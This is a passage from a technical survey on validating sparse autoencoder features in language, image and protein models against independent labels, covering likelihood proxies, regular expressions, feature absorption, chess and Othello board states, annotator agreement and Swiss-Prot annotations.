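A smaller SAE with 512 features, trained on the same model, had just one base64 feature, which seemed to be active on every token of base64 strings. Some of the shortfall for A/1/2357 therefore reflects the size of the dictionary. The published correlation doesn't show how much removing the hexadecimal strings from the test would reduce the shortfall.

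### Concepts shared among several features

For the two scripts, the proxy is close to correct, and most of the known misses are real failures of the feature to activate. Another Arabic feature, A/1/3134, is active on the "al-" prefixes that A/1/3450 misses. Researchers call it absorption when a narrower feature is active in place of a broader one. When a character is split into two bytes, A/1/3450 is typically active only on the last byte, while A/1/3399 is active on the first.

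Hebrew is also divided between features. Most Hebrew characters begin with the byte d7, and a separate feature, A/1/1016, is active on that byte and predicts the one that completes the character. This division can greatly lower recall. If the tokenizer split every letter of a passage into two tokens, a feature active on the second token of every letter, and on no first tokens, would have a recall of 0.5.

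Some of the Hebrew disagreements come from errors in the proxy. The feature is strongly active on spaces and punctuation within Hebrew text, but the proxy, like the Arabic one, doesn't count these as part of the script. The feature's weak activations on other languages with their own scripts do appear to be false positives.

A/1/3450 isn't active on "al-", which counts against the claim that this feature is active on all Arabic script, but not against the claim that the model has features for Arabic script. Testing the second claim would require measuring the whole group of features. Bricken and colleagues displayed all the features active on a snippet of Arabic to show how they fit together, but they reported the correlation only for A/1/3450.

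### When a graded score helps

The script score is almost a yes/no label, and the DNA score works best as one. Likelihoods help most when a token belongs to a concept only to some degree. For example, "fr" is a plausible piece of a base64 string but also a common abbreviation for French. Under the base64 model, a two-character token has a positive score only if it makes up less than 1 in 4,096 tokens, so the score reflects how often the token appears elsewhere. A program that only checked for permitted characters would treat "fr" and "zf" alike.

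Bricken and colleagues saw this difference in the output tokens each feature promotes. The Arabic tokens formed a separate cluster for the Arabic feature, while the tokens for the base64 feature varied gradually from neutral to highly specific, as one would expect if nearly every token made of English letters can occur in base64.

### Concepts without a character model

Bricken and colleagues say they cherry-picked the four features for ease of analysis, and that simple proxies would be hard to define for most of their other features, such as one for text about fantasy games. Such text uses the same characters as any other English. Estimating P(s | fantasy games) from a collection of writing about fantasy games would first require deciding which texts belong in the collection, which is the original labelling problem. The same difficulty arises for "legal text". When members of the same team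 studied more abstract features in a much larger model, they had a language model rate passages instead of using likelihood ratios.

The good results for Arabic and DNA are therefore weak evidence about the typical feature. They show that an SAE can produce some features that closely match an outside definition.

### Later uses

Horn and Elliott (2024), in *Tracking Universal Features Through Fine-Tuning and Model Merging*, adopted the score and its rationale but applied it to single tokens. To see which features persisted, they trained a one-layer model on English and Python code, trained one copy further on the programming language Lua and another on children's stories, and then merged the two copies. A variable-assignment feature, tested on the token "=", had similar scores in all four models: 7.53, 6.58, 7.64 and 7.19. A feature for Python's "except" keyword scored 11.38 in the original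 model, and its closest counterpart in the Lua model scored 8.59.

These numbers are a different kind of evidence from the 2023 labels. A score computed from text alone would be the same for every feature tested on "=" in the same sample. These numbers vary between features, so they appear to depend on the activations too, and to measure how well each feature matches "=" rather than provide independent labels.

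A high ratio can also hide poor precision when the concept is rare. At the Arabic feature's weakest activations, only 25% of tokens are Arabic, but that is still 192 times the rate in the training text, which gives a log-ratio of 5.3. At its strongest activations, where precision is 98%, the log-ratio is only 6.6. Horn and Elliott ran into a similar problem with the "except" feature. Its counterpart in the Lua model had a high score, which alone would have suggested that the feature had survived. But the counterpart was seven times more active on other tokens, and its activations had a correlation of only 0.41 with those of the original. Horn and Elliott concluded that the feature had disappeared, because their cutoff for survival was a correlation of 0.8.

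Biologists have long used similar arithmetic to find binding sites, the short stretches of DNA where gene-regulating proteins attach. A position weight matrix records how often each letter appears at each position in known sites. To score a new stretch, a program divides each letter's frequency at that position by its frequency in DNA generally, then adds up the logarithms of these ratios. A letter with a frequency of 90% at its position and 25% in general adds 1.3 to the score, while one with a frequency of 2% at its position subtracts 2.5. The matrix is a much better model of binding sites than random letters, because it specifies which letters are likely at each position.

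Guan, He and Zhang (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Structure in Small Gene Language Models*, used such labels to test SAE features from HyenaDNA-small-32k, a small model trained on the human genome. They took predicted binding sites on chromosome 14 from JASPAR, a database of these matrices, and kept those with strong enough statistical support. They labelled every letter within a site as positive and counted a feature as active above 0.15. Features that matched known binding patterns had relatively high precision, but their recall varied. Even perfect precision would show only that a feature detects the pattern, because many stretches of DNA that fit a matrix never bind the protein in a living cell.

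Some concepts depend on how tokens are arranged, which a model of independent characters can't express. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) studied a feature that is active on a token if an earlier copy of that token came just before "board". For example, after a text mentions a blackboard, the feature is active on a later "black". They kept the 2023 plots of precision at each activation level but replaced the likelihood ratio with a program that checks for this pattern and returns yes or no. Precision was high except at the weakest activations.

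In a million tokens, they found and read all 68 places where the pattern was present but the feature was inactive. "Board" was not a sensible next word in these places, often because the text contained an even stronger repeated pattern that pointed to another word. As with "5'-TCT", their explanation replaces a claim about what the text contains with one about what should come next. The 68 cases are still misses under the original rule, and calculating recall would also require the number of places where the feature was correctly active.

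## Labels from regular expressions and other programs

If a concept follows a rule, a program can apply the rule without estimating any probabilities. Kissane and colleagues checked for a repeated token before "board" this way. A regular expression describes a pattern of characters, a dictionary lists words, a parser works out the grammatical structure of a text, and a simulator replays a process, such as a chess game, to find its current state. These programs need little compute to label millions of tokens, and their labels don't depend on the feature. Their error rate depends on the concept. A list of month names wrongly marks "March" in "March for Science", and parsers for English make mistakes on long sentences, but a parser for Python can find every function name in a valid program without error.

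### A regular expression for citations

Suppose a feature's interpretation is "academic citations", and the written rule counts any citation that gives an author and a year. A first attempt at a pattern might be:

`\([A-Z][a-z]+( et al\.| and [A-Z][a-z]+)?, \d{4}\)`

A regular expression for citations can match an opening bracket, a capitalized word, optionally "et al." or "and" with a second name, then a comma, a space, four digits and a closing bracket. It finds "(Smith, 2019)", "(Smith et al., 2019)" and "(Smith and Jones, 2019)", but it also makes many mistakes.

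| Text | Pattern | Citation? | Cause of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Paris, 1998) | match | no | a place and year have the same form |
| (Titanic, 1997) | match | no | so do a film and year |
| Smith (2019) | no match | yes | the name is outside the brackets |
| (Smith, 2019; Jones, 2020) | no match | yes | two citations share the brackets |
| (Smith, 2019, p. 4) | no match | yes | a page number follows the year |
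| (McDonald, 2015) | no match | yes | the name has a second capital |
| (Müller, 2010) | no match | yes | "ü" is not in the range a–z |

Most of the misses are easy to fix by loosening the pattern. The false matches are harder to fix because a city called Paris and a scholar called Paris are spelled the same way.

### Measuring the pattern's errors

A list of errors doesn't show how common each one is. To measure this, people need to label an adjudicated sample, a small set of inputs they read carefully without seeing the feature's activations. Every citation under the rule contains a year, so they can skip passages without a four-digit number.

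| Passages | Number | Read by hand | With a citation | Estimated total with a citation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern matches | 2,000 | 200 | 184 | 1,840 |
| No match, but a four-digit number | 18,000 | 300 | 30 | 1,800 |

The pattern's precision is 184 out of 200, or 0.92. Its recall is 1,840 out of 3,640, or about 0.51.

Few concepts have a sign as dependable as the year is for citations. Without such a sign, someone would have to sample the other 80,000 passages too, and finding rare misses in a group that large takes a lot of reading. If someone read 400 of those passages and found no citation, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 400 (the usual 95% upper limit), or about 600 missed passages.

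The pattern's errors then reappear in the feature's score. A perfect feature, active on exactly the 3,640 passages with citations, would have an apparent precision of 0.51, because the pattern marks only 1,840 of them. Its apparent recall would be 0.92, because it is inactive on the pattern's 160 false matches. A researcher who hadn't checked the pattern would conclude that about half of the feature's activity was unrelated to citations.

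### From characters to tokens

A regular expression matches characters, but a feature has a value at each token. Most tokenizers can output where each token starts and ends, so a program can mark every token that overlaps a match. Token boundaries don't always line up with the match. For instance, one token may contain both the closing bracket of a match and the full stop after it. Counting any overlap as positive is a reasonable convention, provided the researcher chooses it before seeing scores.

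A bigger problem is that most language models process text from left to right, so at the opening bracket of "(Smith, 2019)" they have not yet processed the text that identifies it as a citation. If every citation is seven tokens long and the feature is active only on the last three, its recall by token is 3/7, or 0.43, even though it detects every citation. One solution is to count a citation as detected if the feature is active on any of its tokens, while still counting false positives token by token.

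### Patterns written from a feature's activations

The citation pattern starts from the concept. Two recent projects start from the feature instead and write a pattern to describe it.

*Semantic Regexes* introduces a structured language for describing model features. A symbol, such as `[:symbol color:]`, matches an exact string. A lexeme matches all forms of a word, such as "colors" and "coloring", and a field matches members of a category, such as "red" and "blue". A context restricts a pattern to one subject, so a pattern for colours in the context of politics matches "Green Party" but not "green apple". A description can combine these parts, as in `[:field time:][:symbol p.m.:]`.

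A language model writes each of these expressions from the feature's ten strongest examples. A language model also judges which texts match, so despite the name, no program runs the expressions. An ordinary program could match the symbols, and a list of word forms would cover the lexemes, but matching fields and contexts requires judging meaning.

By automated measures, the expressions were about as accurate as descriptions in plain English. Their median length was 41 characters, compared with 55 and 139 for two plain-English methods. When the model described the same feature again from different examples, it produced an identical expression 33.6% of the time, while the other methods repeated their descriptions 12.2% and 0% of the time. In a study, 24 AI experts read descriptions and wrote phrases that should or shouldn't activate the feature. On 9 of 12 features, they did at least as well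 with the expressions as with plain English.

Some ambiguity remains. `[:field musician:]` describes a feature active on names like "Taylor Swift", but it wrongly suggests that "guitarist" would activate the feature too. The language also leaves open whether the symbol "fruit" matches "Fruit", which a real program would have to specify.

In *Routing Without Embeddings*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) produced executable patterns. They wanted a fast way to decide which of several language models should answer a query, and used SAE features to guide their choice of which text properties to measure. They sorted the 16,384 features of an SAE for Gemma 2 2B into 128 families of features that tended to be active in the same documents. A language model read descriptions of each family's features and wrote regular expressions to imitate them. It then proposed revisions based on how well each expression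 tracked the family's activity across 13,394 documents, and the researchers kept the best-scoring expression.

They tested the expressions on 6,641 other documents with a rank correlation, which is 1 if the expression and the family put the documents in the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The average was 0.47, compared with 0.39 without the revisions and 0.29 when the model wrote expressions without any information about the SAE. The instructions ruled out ordinary English content words, so an expression could imitate a family of features about medicine, for example, only through things like punctuation, digits and capital letters. The method worked as well for choosing between models as the best neural text encoder they tried.

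A pattern tuned to match the feature's activations describes the feature but can't validate an interpretation of it. Suppose the citation feature is also active on "(Titanic, 1997)". A pattern that matches film titles then scores better than one that excludes them, so tuning copies the feature's mistakes into the pattern. Testing on new documents doesn't help, because the feature makes the same mistakes there. High agreement on new text is good evidence that the feature responds to a capitalized word and a year in brackets, but not that it detects citations, since nobody compared the feature or the pattern with actual citations.

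### First letters

When the citation pattern and the feature disagree, either may be wrong, but a program can identify a word's first letter without error. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) used this label to test SAEs for several small language models, mainly Gemma 2 2B. They chose tokens made only of English letters, apart from an optional leading space. They prompted the models for each token's first letter and measured the feature activations at that token.

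For comparison, they trained a linear probe for each letter. A linear probe is a simple classifier that uses the labels to find a direction in the model's activations. They paired each probe with the most similar SAE feature and scored both by F1, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R). No SAE's features scored as high as the probes. Letter features in the sparsest SAEs tended to have high precision and low recall, while those in the least sparse had the reverse.

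Feature 6510 in an SAE for layer 3 looked like a good detector of words starting with S, with an F1 of 0.81. It was active on most such words but not on "short". Feature 1085 was active on that word instead, and it responds to "short", "SHORT" and other variants of that one word.

This is absorption, and it results from how SAEs are trained. Suppose the model's activations on "short" are the sum s + t, where s is a direction for "starts with S", t is a direction for the word itself, and the two are perpendicular with length 1. An SAE with one feature for each direction must activate both features at 1 to reproduce this sum. But because "short" always starts with S, the SAE can instead give its "short" feature the combined direction (s + t)/√2 with an activation of √2, and leave the "starts with S" feature at zero. The sum is the same, but only one feature is active and the total activation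 falls from 2 to about 1.41. Training rewards sparsity, so it favours the second solution.

Chanin and colleagues saw this in artificial data with four known directions. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but when one occurred only in the presence of another, the broader feature did not activate wherever the narrower one was active.

In the real SAE, the "short" feature had only about a fifth of feature 6510's similarity to the S probe, but it was about five times as active, so it supplied a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction. Setting it to zero damaged the model's spelling of "short" far more than setting any other feature to zero. After the researchers removed the S component from the feature's direction, setting the feature to zero had no significant effect.

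### Measuring absorption

To count such cases, Chanin and colleagues went through these steps for each letter:

1. Find the letter's main features. There may be more than one, since some SAEs have separate features for "L" and "l". An extra feature counts if adding it raises F1 by more than 0.03.
2. Collect the tokens that the probe classifies correctly but on which all the main features are silent.
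3. On each of these tokens, estimate how much removing each active feature would hurt the model's spelling.
4. Count the token as absorbed if the most important feature points at least slightly in the probe's direction (a cosine similarity above 0.025) and its effect exceeds the runner-up's by at least 1.0.
5. Divide the number of absorbed tokens by the number that the probe classifies correctly.

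They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and it was more common in larger and sparser SAEs. The count is conservative because it ignores tokens on which the main feature is weakly active and tokens on which several features together represent the letter. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then the model has copied the letter to a later token.

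In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) built a version of the absorption measure that works in every layer and includes partial and shared absorption. They ran it on seven types of SAE with about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 features. Absorption got worse with size for every type, although only slightly for Matryoshka SAEs, which learn broad and narrow features together. The scores that a language model gave to feature descriptions generally improved with size, so anyone relying on those scores alone would have missed the worsening absorption.

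Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) used first-letter labels on 168,964 tokens to test 36 SAEs for Gemma 2 2B in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*. For each letter, they considered the features active on at least 70% of the letter's tokens and selected the one active on the fewest tokens overall. Only 5% of the selected features came close to matching their letter. Most often, the selected feature was active on nearly all of the letter's tokens but on 2.7 times as many tokens in total. The feature for B, for example, was also active on "getBean" and "listBox". These features are better described as "has the letter near the start" than as "starts with the letter", though neither description is exact.

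A language model's rule for the B feature scored 0.93 on a held-out sample, but labelling every token in the vocabulary showed that its F1 there was 0.55. The sample had equal numbers of tokens from each group, so being too broad barely lowered a rule's score.

Zhang and colleagues also examined which features activate when a letter feature fails to. In one SAE, the S feature missed 682 test tokens, and 486 of these were cases of absorption. A single feature accounted for 306 of the 486. It responded to the letters "st" anywhere, including in "isStatic" and "RestController", rather than to a particular word starting with S, and only 56% of its tokens started with S. The saving described above doesn't fully explain this case, because a feature that carries the "starts with S" direction would also add it to "RestController", which doesn't start with S.

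Across the SAEs, other features had absorbed only 19% of the tokens that the letters' features missed. Many of the remaining misses were foreign words. The B feature did not activate on 84 Indonesian verbs beginning with "ber-" that the probe classified correctly, and only one of these was absorbed. Zhang and colleagues attribute such misses to the language model, which encodes the first letter of these words weakly. Exact labels prove that the feature missed the token, but a further test is needed to determine whether the SAE or the language model is responsible.

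### Chess and Othello

Board games provide exact labels for concepts that are much less obvious from the text. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright et al., 2024) used two small language models trained only on lists of moves, one from 16 million human chess games and the other from 20 million random Othello games. A program can replay the moves to compute the exact board position, and earlier work had shown that the models represent this position internally.

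A board-state property is a yes/no question about the position, such as whether there is a white knight on f3. Chess has 768 such properties (64 squares times 12 kinds of piece), and Othello has 128. The researchers added strategic properties for chess, such as whether a piece is pinned (unable to move without exposing its king). They read the features between moves because there is no definite position to label partway through "Nf3". They did this only before White's moves because the models represent pieces as "mine" and "yours", so the meaning of a feature flips with each turn.

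They scored each SAE in two ways. Coverage asks whether single features match single properties. For each property, they found the feature with the highest F1, and then averaged these scores:

coverage = average over properties g of [ highest F1 of any feature for g ]

Board reconstruction tests whether the features together reveal the position. For each property, the researchers used 1,000 games to list all the features that detected it with a precision of at least 0.95. In 1,000 other games, they predicted that a property was present if any feature on its list was active, and computed the F1 of the resulting board. For both scores, they counted a feature as active above some fraction of its maximum, and chose the fraction that gave the best result.

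| | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best SAE, model with random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Best SAE, trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probe, trained model | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Reconstruction is much higher than coverage because many features detect combinations, such as a white pawn on e4 together with a white knight on f3. Such a feature has perfect precision for each piece but low recall, since either piece is often there without the other. Low coverage therefore means that the SAE's features don't correspond to the properties on the researchers' list, not that the SAE lost the information. A different list would have given a different score.

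SAEs with 8,192 features scored better than those with 4,096, although the two sizes looked equally good on the usual measures of sparsity and how well they preserved the model's predictions.

### Two controls

A low score reflects a failure of the SAE only if the language model encodes the property, so Karvonen and colleagues used probes to check whether it does. They also trained an SAE on a chess model with random weights to check whether the property can be guessed from the surface of the text, because a high score isn't impressive if it can. All the numbers in this table are F1 scores.

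| Property of the player to move | Probe, trained model | Best SAE feature, trained model | Best SAE feature, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is in check | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.13 |
| Has a queen | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Can still castle | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.65 |
| Can give check | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Has a fork | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.07 |

Forks (attacks on two pieces at once) fail the first condition. Even a probe trained on the labels reaches only 0.68, so the model may not represent forks clearly enough for an SAE to find them, or it may represent them in a form that a linear probe can't detect.

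The label for having a queen fails the second test. A feature from an untrained model scores 0.93 on it, probably because players tend to lose their queens as the game goes on, so the move number predicts the label well. The trained model's 0.96 is therefore weak evidence that its feature tracks the board.

The SAE fails most clearly on "can give check." The probe shows that the information is there, but the best feature is barely better than one from the random model. The score of 0.52 may reflect no detection at all, because an always-active feature would score that much if the property held in 35% of positions.

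Pieces that haven't moved cause a similar problem, because early in a game the position of a token in the text is enough to guess most of the board. An SAE trained on the first layer of the chess model, where probes find very little information about the board, had a reconstruction score of 0.52 when pieces on their starting squares were counted and 0.01 when they were left out. The researchers left them out of the main results.

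### Formal languages

A grammar that generates text can also label it. In *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024) trained small models on three artificial languages: matched brackets, arithmetic expressions, and a simple fragment of English with a sixty-word vocabulary.

In the arithmetic language, each operator comes before the numbers or expressions it applies to, and a counter tracks how many expressions are still needed. The counter starts at 1, and each token that takes n arguments changes it by n − 1. For "plus, minus, 3, 5", where "minus" takes one argument, the counter goes from 1 to 2, stays at 2, then falls to 1 and then 0. One SAE feature was active almost exactly when the counter was 1, with a correlation of 0.97. In the English fragment, the features for adjectives and adverbs had correlations of 0.985 and 0.999 with the grammar's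 labels. The lowest correlation among the reported features was 0.81, for one that tracked brackets.

Menon and colleagues then set the counter feature to zero, its maximum and the negative of its maximum while the model completed unfinished expressions. If the model had relied on the feature, it should have stopped too early or too late. In all the examples they show, the model still added exactly the required number of expressions at every setting. Changing the adjective feature also had essentially no visible effect.

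Letters, chess positions and brackets have exact labels because people defined them by exact rules. Most of the concepts researchers name when they interpret features have no such rules. Karvonen and colleagues note in *SAEBench* that tests based on reliable labels cover only a small part of what a language model encodes and only a fraction of each SAE's features. A program can determine that a feature for words starting with "s" missed "short", but not whether a feature for legal text should have activated on a newspaper report of a trial.

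## Labels from human annotators and expert databases

Human annotators can use a written rule to decide cases that a program can't, such as whether a newspaper report of a trial counts as legal text. They can also recognize a concept when its usual words are missing. *Explanations that Transfer* (Bouchacourt and Brison, 2026) examined SAE features in a medical search system, including one described as "laboratory". The feature stayed at zero on a passage that recommended liver function tests every three months but contained neither "laboratory" nor "monitoring". A keyword list would have missed the passage too, but a doctor would probably have labeled it as being about laboratory tests, which would have revealed the feature's error.

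### Three tasks for human annotators

"Human evaluation" can mean several different tasks. For a feature interpreted as "legal text", an annotator might do any of these:

- **Label the concept.** The annotator reads passages, applies the written rule and marks the legal text, without any information about the feature.
- **Judge a description.** The annotator compares the words "legal text" with passages, often ones that activate the feature, and decides whether they fit.
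- **Rate the feature.** The annotator reads activating passages and scores how clear a pattern they form.

Human labels are independent of a feature only when annotators judge whether each passage contains the concept, without knowing where the feature is active. If a feature is thought to represent legal text, an annotator who knows that it is active on a tennis report may label the report as legal because it mentions a court. People who judge feature descriptions or rate features also tend to see mostly passages that activate the feature, so they can't find the contracts that fail to activate it.

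*Validating the Clinical Utility of CineECG 3D Reconstructions through Cross-Modal Feature Attribution* (2026) studies which parts of a heartbeat influence a model's diagnosis, but its blind protocol would also suit feature labels. Two experts worked independently on 20 heart recordings, half of them normal, on a website that hid the original diagnoses and the model's predictions. They marked the important parts of each heartbeat using time windows with a fixed minimum length, which makes the two experts' marks easier to compare. To label text for a feature, the website would hide the activations and mix activating passages with others in random order. The annotators would need the rule for legal text, but they could apply it without knowing that a feature existed.

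### Network Dissection

Labels made for another purpose are almost automatically independent of the model being tested. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) combined several existing image datasets into one called Broden. It has labels for scenes, objects, parts of objects, materials and textures, many of them outlined pixel by pixel. A program added labels for eleven colours, and none of the labels in Broden depended on the networks being tested.

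The networks were image classifiers, in which each unit (the equivalent of a neuron) has a value at every point of a coarse grid laid over the image. The method has four steps:

1. Find the level that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of grid points across the dataset.
2. Enlarge the grid to the size of the image and mark the pixels above that level.
3. For each concept, count the pixels that are both marked and labelled, and divide by the number that are either marked or labelled. This ratio is the intersection over union (IoU).
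4. Name the unit after the concept with the highest IoU, provided the IoU is above 0.04.

The cutoff of 0.04 is very lenient. If a unit marks 100 pixels and the concept covers 100, an overlap of 8 pixels is enough, which is a precision and recall of 0.08. The cutoff can't be much higher, however, because the method marks so few pixels. If a concept covers 5% of all pixels, a unit whose marked pixels all fall within the concept would still score at most about 0.1.

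A control experiment tested whether such a low cutoff would let almost anything count as a match. Bau and colleagues replaced the 256 units in the last such layer of one network with random mixtures of the same units. The mixtures carried the same information but matched 80% fewer distinct concepts, so the matches depend on the units themselves. Bau and colleagues also found that changing the cutoff altered the number of matches but not the ranking of the networks, which makes the method better suited to comparing networks than to proving what a single unit detects.

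The method can only label a unit with a concept from its dataset, Broden. For one unit, a person looking at its top images wrote "horizontal lines", while the method chose "crosswalk". To see how common such problems were, Bau and colleagues showed crowd workers fifteen image patches that strongly activated a unit and asked whether a phrase described most of them. They tested only units that people had already been able to name. In the highest layer, workers accepted 71% of the method's names and 91% of the names written by people. In the lowest layer, they accepted 37% and 82%. The method did worse there because Broden has few concepts for the simple patterns that those units detect. The workers judged only descriptions, so their answers don't show how often a unit failed to respond to its concept.

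*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) reports that only about a quarter of the dataset's concepts match any unit. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) applies the same general approach to SAE features in image models.

### The medical experts

Bouchacourt and Brison asked five medical experts to rate, from 1 to 4, how likely a feature was to be active on a passage, given the passage and a machine-written description of the feature. The test used 30 features and 30 passages, half of which activated the feature in question.

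The experts' average ratings correctly classified all 15 inactive passages and 12 of the 15 activating ones, or 27 of 30 overall. If one activating and one inactive passage were picked at random, the activating one would have the higher rating 92% of the time.

This is a better test than showing people a list of top examples, because it includes inactive passages and the experts had to commit to a prediction. But the features came from the 60 with the highest interpretability scores, out of more than 2,000, so the result doesn't describe a typical feature. The sample is also small, as Bouchacourt and Brison acknowledge. With 27 of 30 correct, the true rate could be from about 73% to 98%, and about one passage per feature is far too few to estimate any single feature's precision or recall.

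The experts were also asked whether a feature would be active, not whether the concept was present, so their answers are not quite concept labels. An expert who expected a "kidney disease" feature to respond to any mention of kidneys might answer yes for a passage about healthy kidneys. To produce independent labels, the experts would apply a written definition of kidney disease to randomly chosen passages without being told about the feature.

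### Ratings of interpretability

The team that found the Arabic script feature A/1/3450 in 2023 also measured how interpretable their other features were. They divided each feature's range of activations into eleven intervals, so that weak activations would count as much as strong ones. One annotator scored 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons. The annotator was blinded, presumably to whether each item was a feature or a neuron, but was also one of the paper's authors.

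The annotator first wrote an interpretation of the feature and then gave points under a rubric:

| Question | Points |
|---|---|
| How confident is the annotator in the interpretation? | 0–3 |
| How well do the activating tokens fit it? | 0–5 |
| How well do the output tokens that the feature promotes fit it? | 0–3 |
| If some of those output tokens don't fit, are their effects clearly separate from the rest? | 0–1 |
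| How specific is the interpretation? | 0–3 |

The maximum score is 14, because the fourth question applies only when the third gets less than full marks. The median was 12 for the features' intervals and 0 for neurons, meaning the annotator usually couldn't even guess what a neuron represented.

A gap that large is good evidence that features are easier to interpret than neurons, but much weaker evidence that any particular interpretation is correct. The annotator wrote each interpretation from the activations and then judged whether the activations fitted it, so a feature that did not activate on half of all Arabic text could still get the highest score. With only one annotator, we also can't tell whether someone else would have given similar scores.

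Names that people write after looking at activations are interpretations, like machine-written descriptions, and can be just as vague. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) re-examined human-written names for 722 SAE features and found only 235 different ones. "Plural nouns" was the name of 101 features, some with notes saying they were active in algebra or in scientific text. If a researcher labelled every plural noun in a corpus, a feature for plural nouns in algebra would have high precision but very low recall, because its name left out half of the interpretation.

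### How much annotators agree

Labels from one person may reflect that person's habits, so at least two people should label some of the same passages. The share on which they agree is misleading on its own, because two people who answered at random would also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the agreement expected if both annotators kept their overall share of "yes" answers but gave them to random passages. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Here are two invented examples with 100 passages each:

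| | Common concept | Rare concept |
|---|---|---|
| Both say yes | 15 | 1 |
| Only the first says yes | 5 | 2 |
| Only the second says yes | 5 | 2 |
| Both say no | 75 | 95 |
| Observed agreement | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Chance agreement | 0.68 | 0.94 |
| Kappa | 0.69 | 0.31 |

For the common concept, each annotator says yes 20% of the time, so chance agreement is 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68. The annotators agree more often on the rare concept, but nearly all of that agreement is on passages that obviously lack it. For the rare concept, at least one annotator says yes to five passages, but both say yes to only one of them. Most concepts that features seem to detect are rare, so high raw agreement is weak evidence that the labels are reliable.

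*From Input to Output* (2026) reports raw agreement and kappa for two annotators who assessed interpretations of 40 features. For 92.5% of the features, they agreed on whether the interpretation was plausible enough to pass (kappa 0.83). They agreed on 70% when choosing among three descriptions of how a feature's input and output meanings were related (kappa 0.58). These figures imply that chance agreement was about 57% for the first question and 29% for the second. It was higher for the first because that question had only two possible answers.

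Without that correction, some published figures are hard to interpret. In *C²R* (2026), three people predicted activations from descriptions of 30 features, and their predictions matched a language model's 97.3% of the time. If most of the text plainly didn't activate the features, much of that agreement would have come from both the people and the model predicting "inactive".

Conventional scales name different levels of kappa. For example, *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) follows one in calling 0.83 substantial to near-perfect. It is more useful to compare how well the annotators agree with each other and how well the feature agrees with one of them. In the common-concept example, each annotator marked 20 passages and they shared 15, so the second annotator has a precision and recall of 0.75 against the first. A feature that also scores 0.75 against the first annotator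 agrees with that person as well as another person does. A higher score might only mean that the feature matches some of the first annotator's quirks.

Low agreement can have several causes. The rule may be vague, in which case the disagreements will cluster around one kind of case, such as news reports that quote a statute, and adding a sentence to the rule may fix them. The annotators may not know enough about the subject, in which case lawyers would agree with each other more than other people do. Or the concept may have no sharp boundary. If careful experts with a detailed rule still disagree about many passages, a yes/no label doesn't suit the concept, and it would make sense to score the feature on the passages where they agree and look at the contested ones separately.

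An example from education suggests that a vague category can contribute to low model scores. In *Interpretability from the Ground Up* (2025), human raters labelled features of students' answers 0, 1 or 2. Their agreement was acceptable, with values between 0.667 and 0.8 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that works for more than two raters. Models trained to imitate the raters scored around 0.9 or higher on label 0, but between 0.11 and 0.68 on label 1. The study attributes the lower scores to label 1 being both ambiguous and rare, though someone who saw only the scores might have blamed the models.

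High agreement between annotators doesn't make their labels correct. Two people with no medical training might wrongly agree that a passage about liver function tests has nothing to do with laboratories.

### Protein features and Swiss-Prot

Few annotators could label zinc-binding sites from a list of amino acids. Biologists have recorded many of these sites in Swiss-Prot, the part of the UniProt protein database that experts curate from experiments and published papers. Its annotations mark parts of a protein with known structure or function, and the curators made them without looking at SAE features.

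In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) used Swiss-Prot to score SAE features from ESM-2, a language model trained on protein sequences. They converted the Swiss-Prot annotations for 50,000 proteins into yes/no labels for each amino acid, which gave 433 concepts with enough examples. They tried five activation thresholds for each feature-concept pair and kept the one with the highest F1. With so many combinations, some would score well by luck, so they chose the best pairs on half of the proteins and reported scores on the other half.

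The ordinary F1 score penalized narrow features. Many annotations cover a whole domain, a section of a protein that may be hundreds of amino acids long, while a feature may be active at only one or two key positions. For example, feature f/7653 was active on two amino acids in each tyrosine recombinase domain and nowhere else in the test data, so its precision was perfect but its recall was only 0.011.

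Simon and Zou therefore kept precision as the share of activating amino acids that lie in the right kind of domain, but redefined recall as the share of domains where the feature activates at least once. For f/7653, this raises recall from 0.011 to 1, and F1 from about 0.02 to 1.

The new recall is reasonable for finding recombinases, but perfect recall now means only that the feature is active somewhere in each domain, not that it marks the whole domain. Features that are active often can also get high recall easily. A feature for leucine, one of the most common amino acids, will be active somewhere in almost any long domain. Its recall will then be close to 1, and it will pass the F1 cutoff of 0.5 if its precision is just above one third. It can reach that precision by chance if the concept covers more than a third of the amino acids in the test data. For widespread concepts, papers should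 report the base rate next to the score.

With this measure, up to 2,548 features per layer matched a concept with an F1 above 0.5, covering up to 143 concepts. At most 46 single neurons did so, covering at most 15 concepts.

To find out how many of the matches between features and biological concepts depended on training, Simon and Zou shuffled the values within each of the model's weight matrices, then trained and scored new SAEs. Hundreds of the new features matched individual amino acids, but none matched a more complex biological concept. The model receives amino acids as its input, so a feature can detect leucine even if the model has learned nothing. Only the matches with more complex concepts are evidence that the model learned some biology in training.

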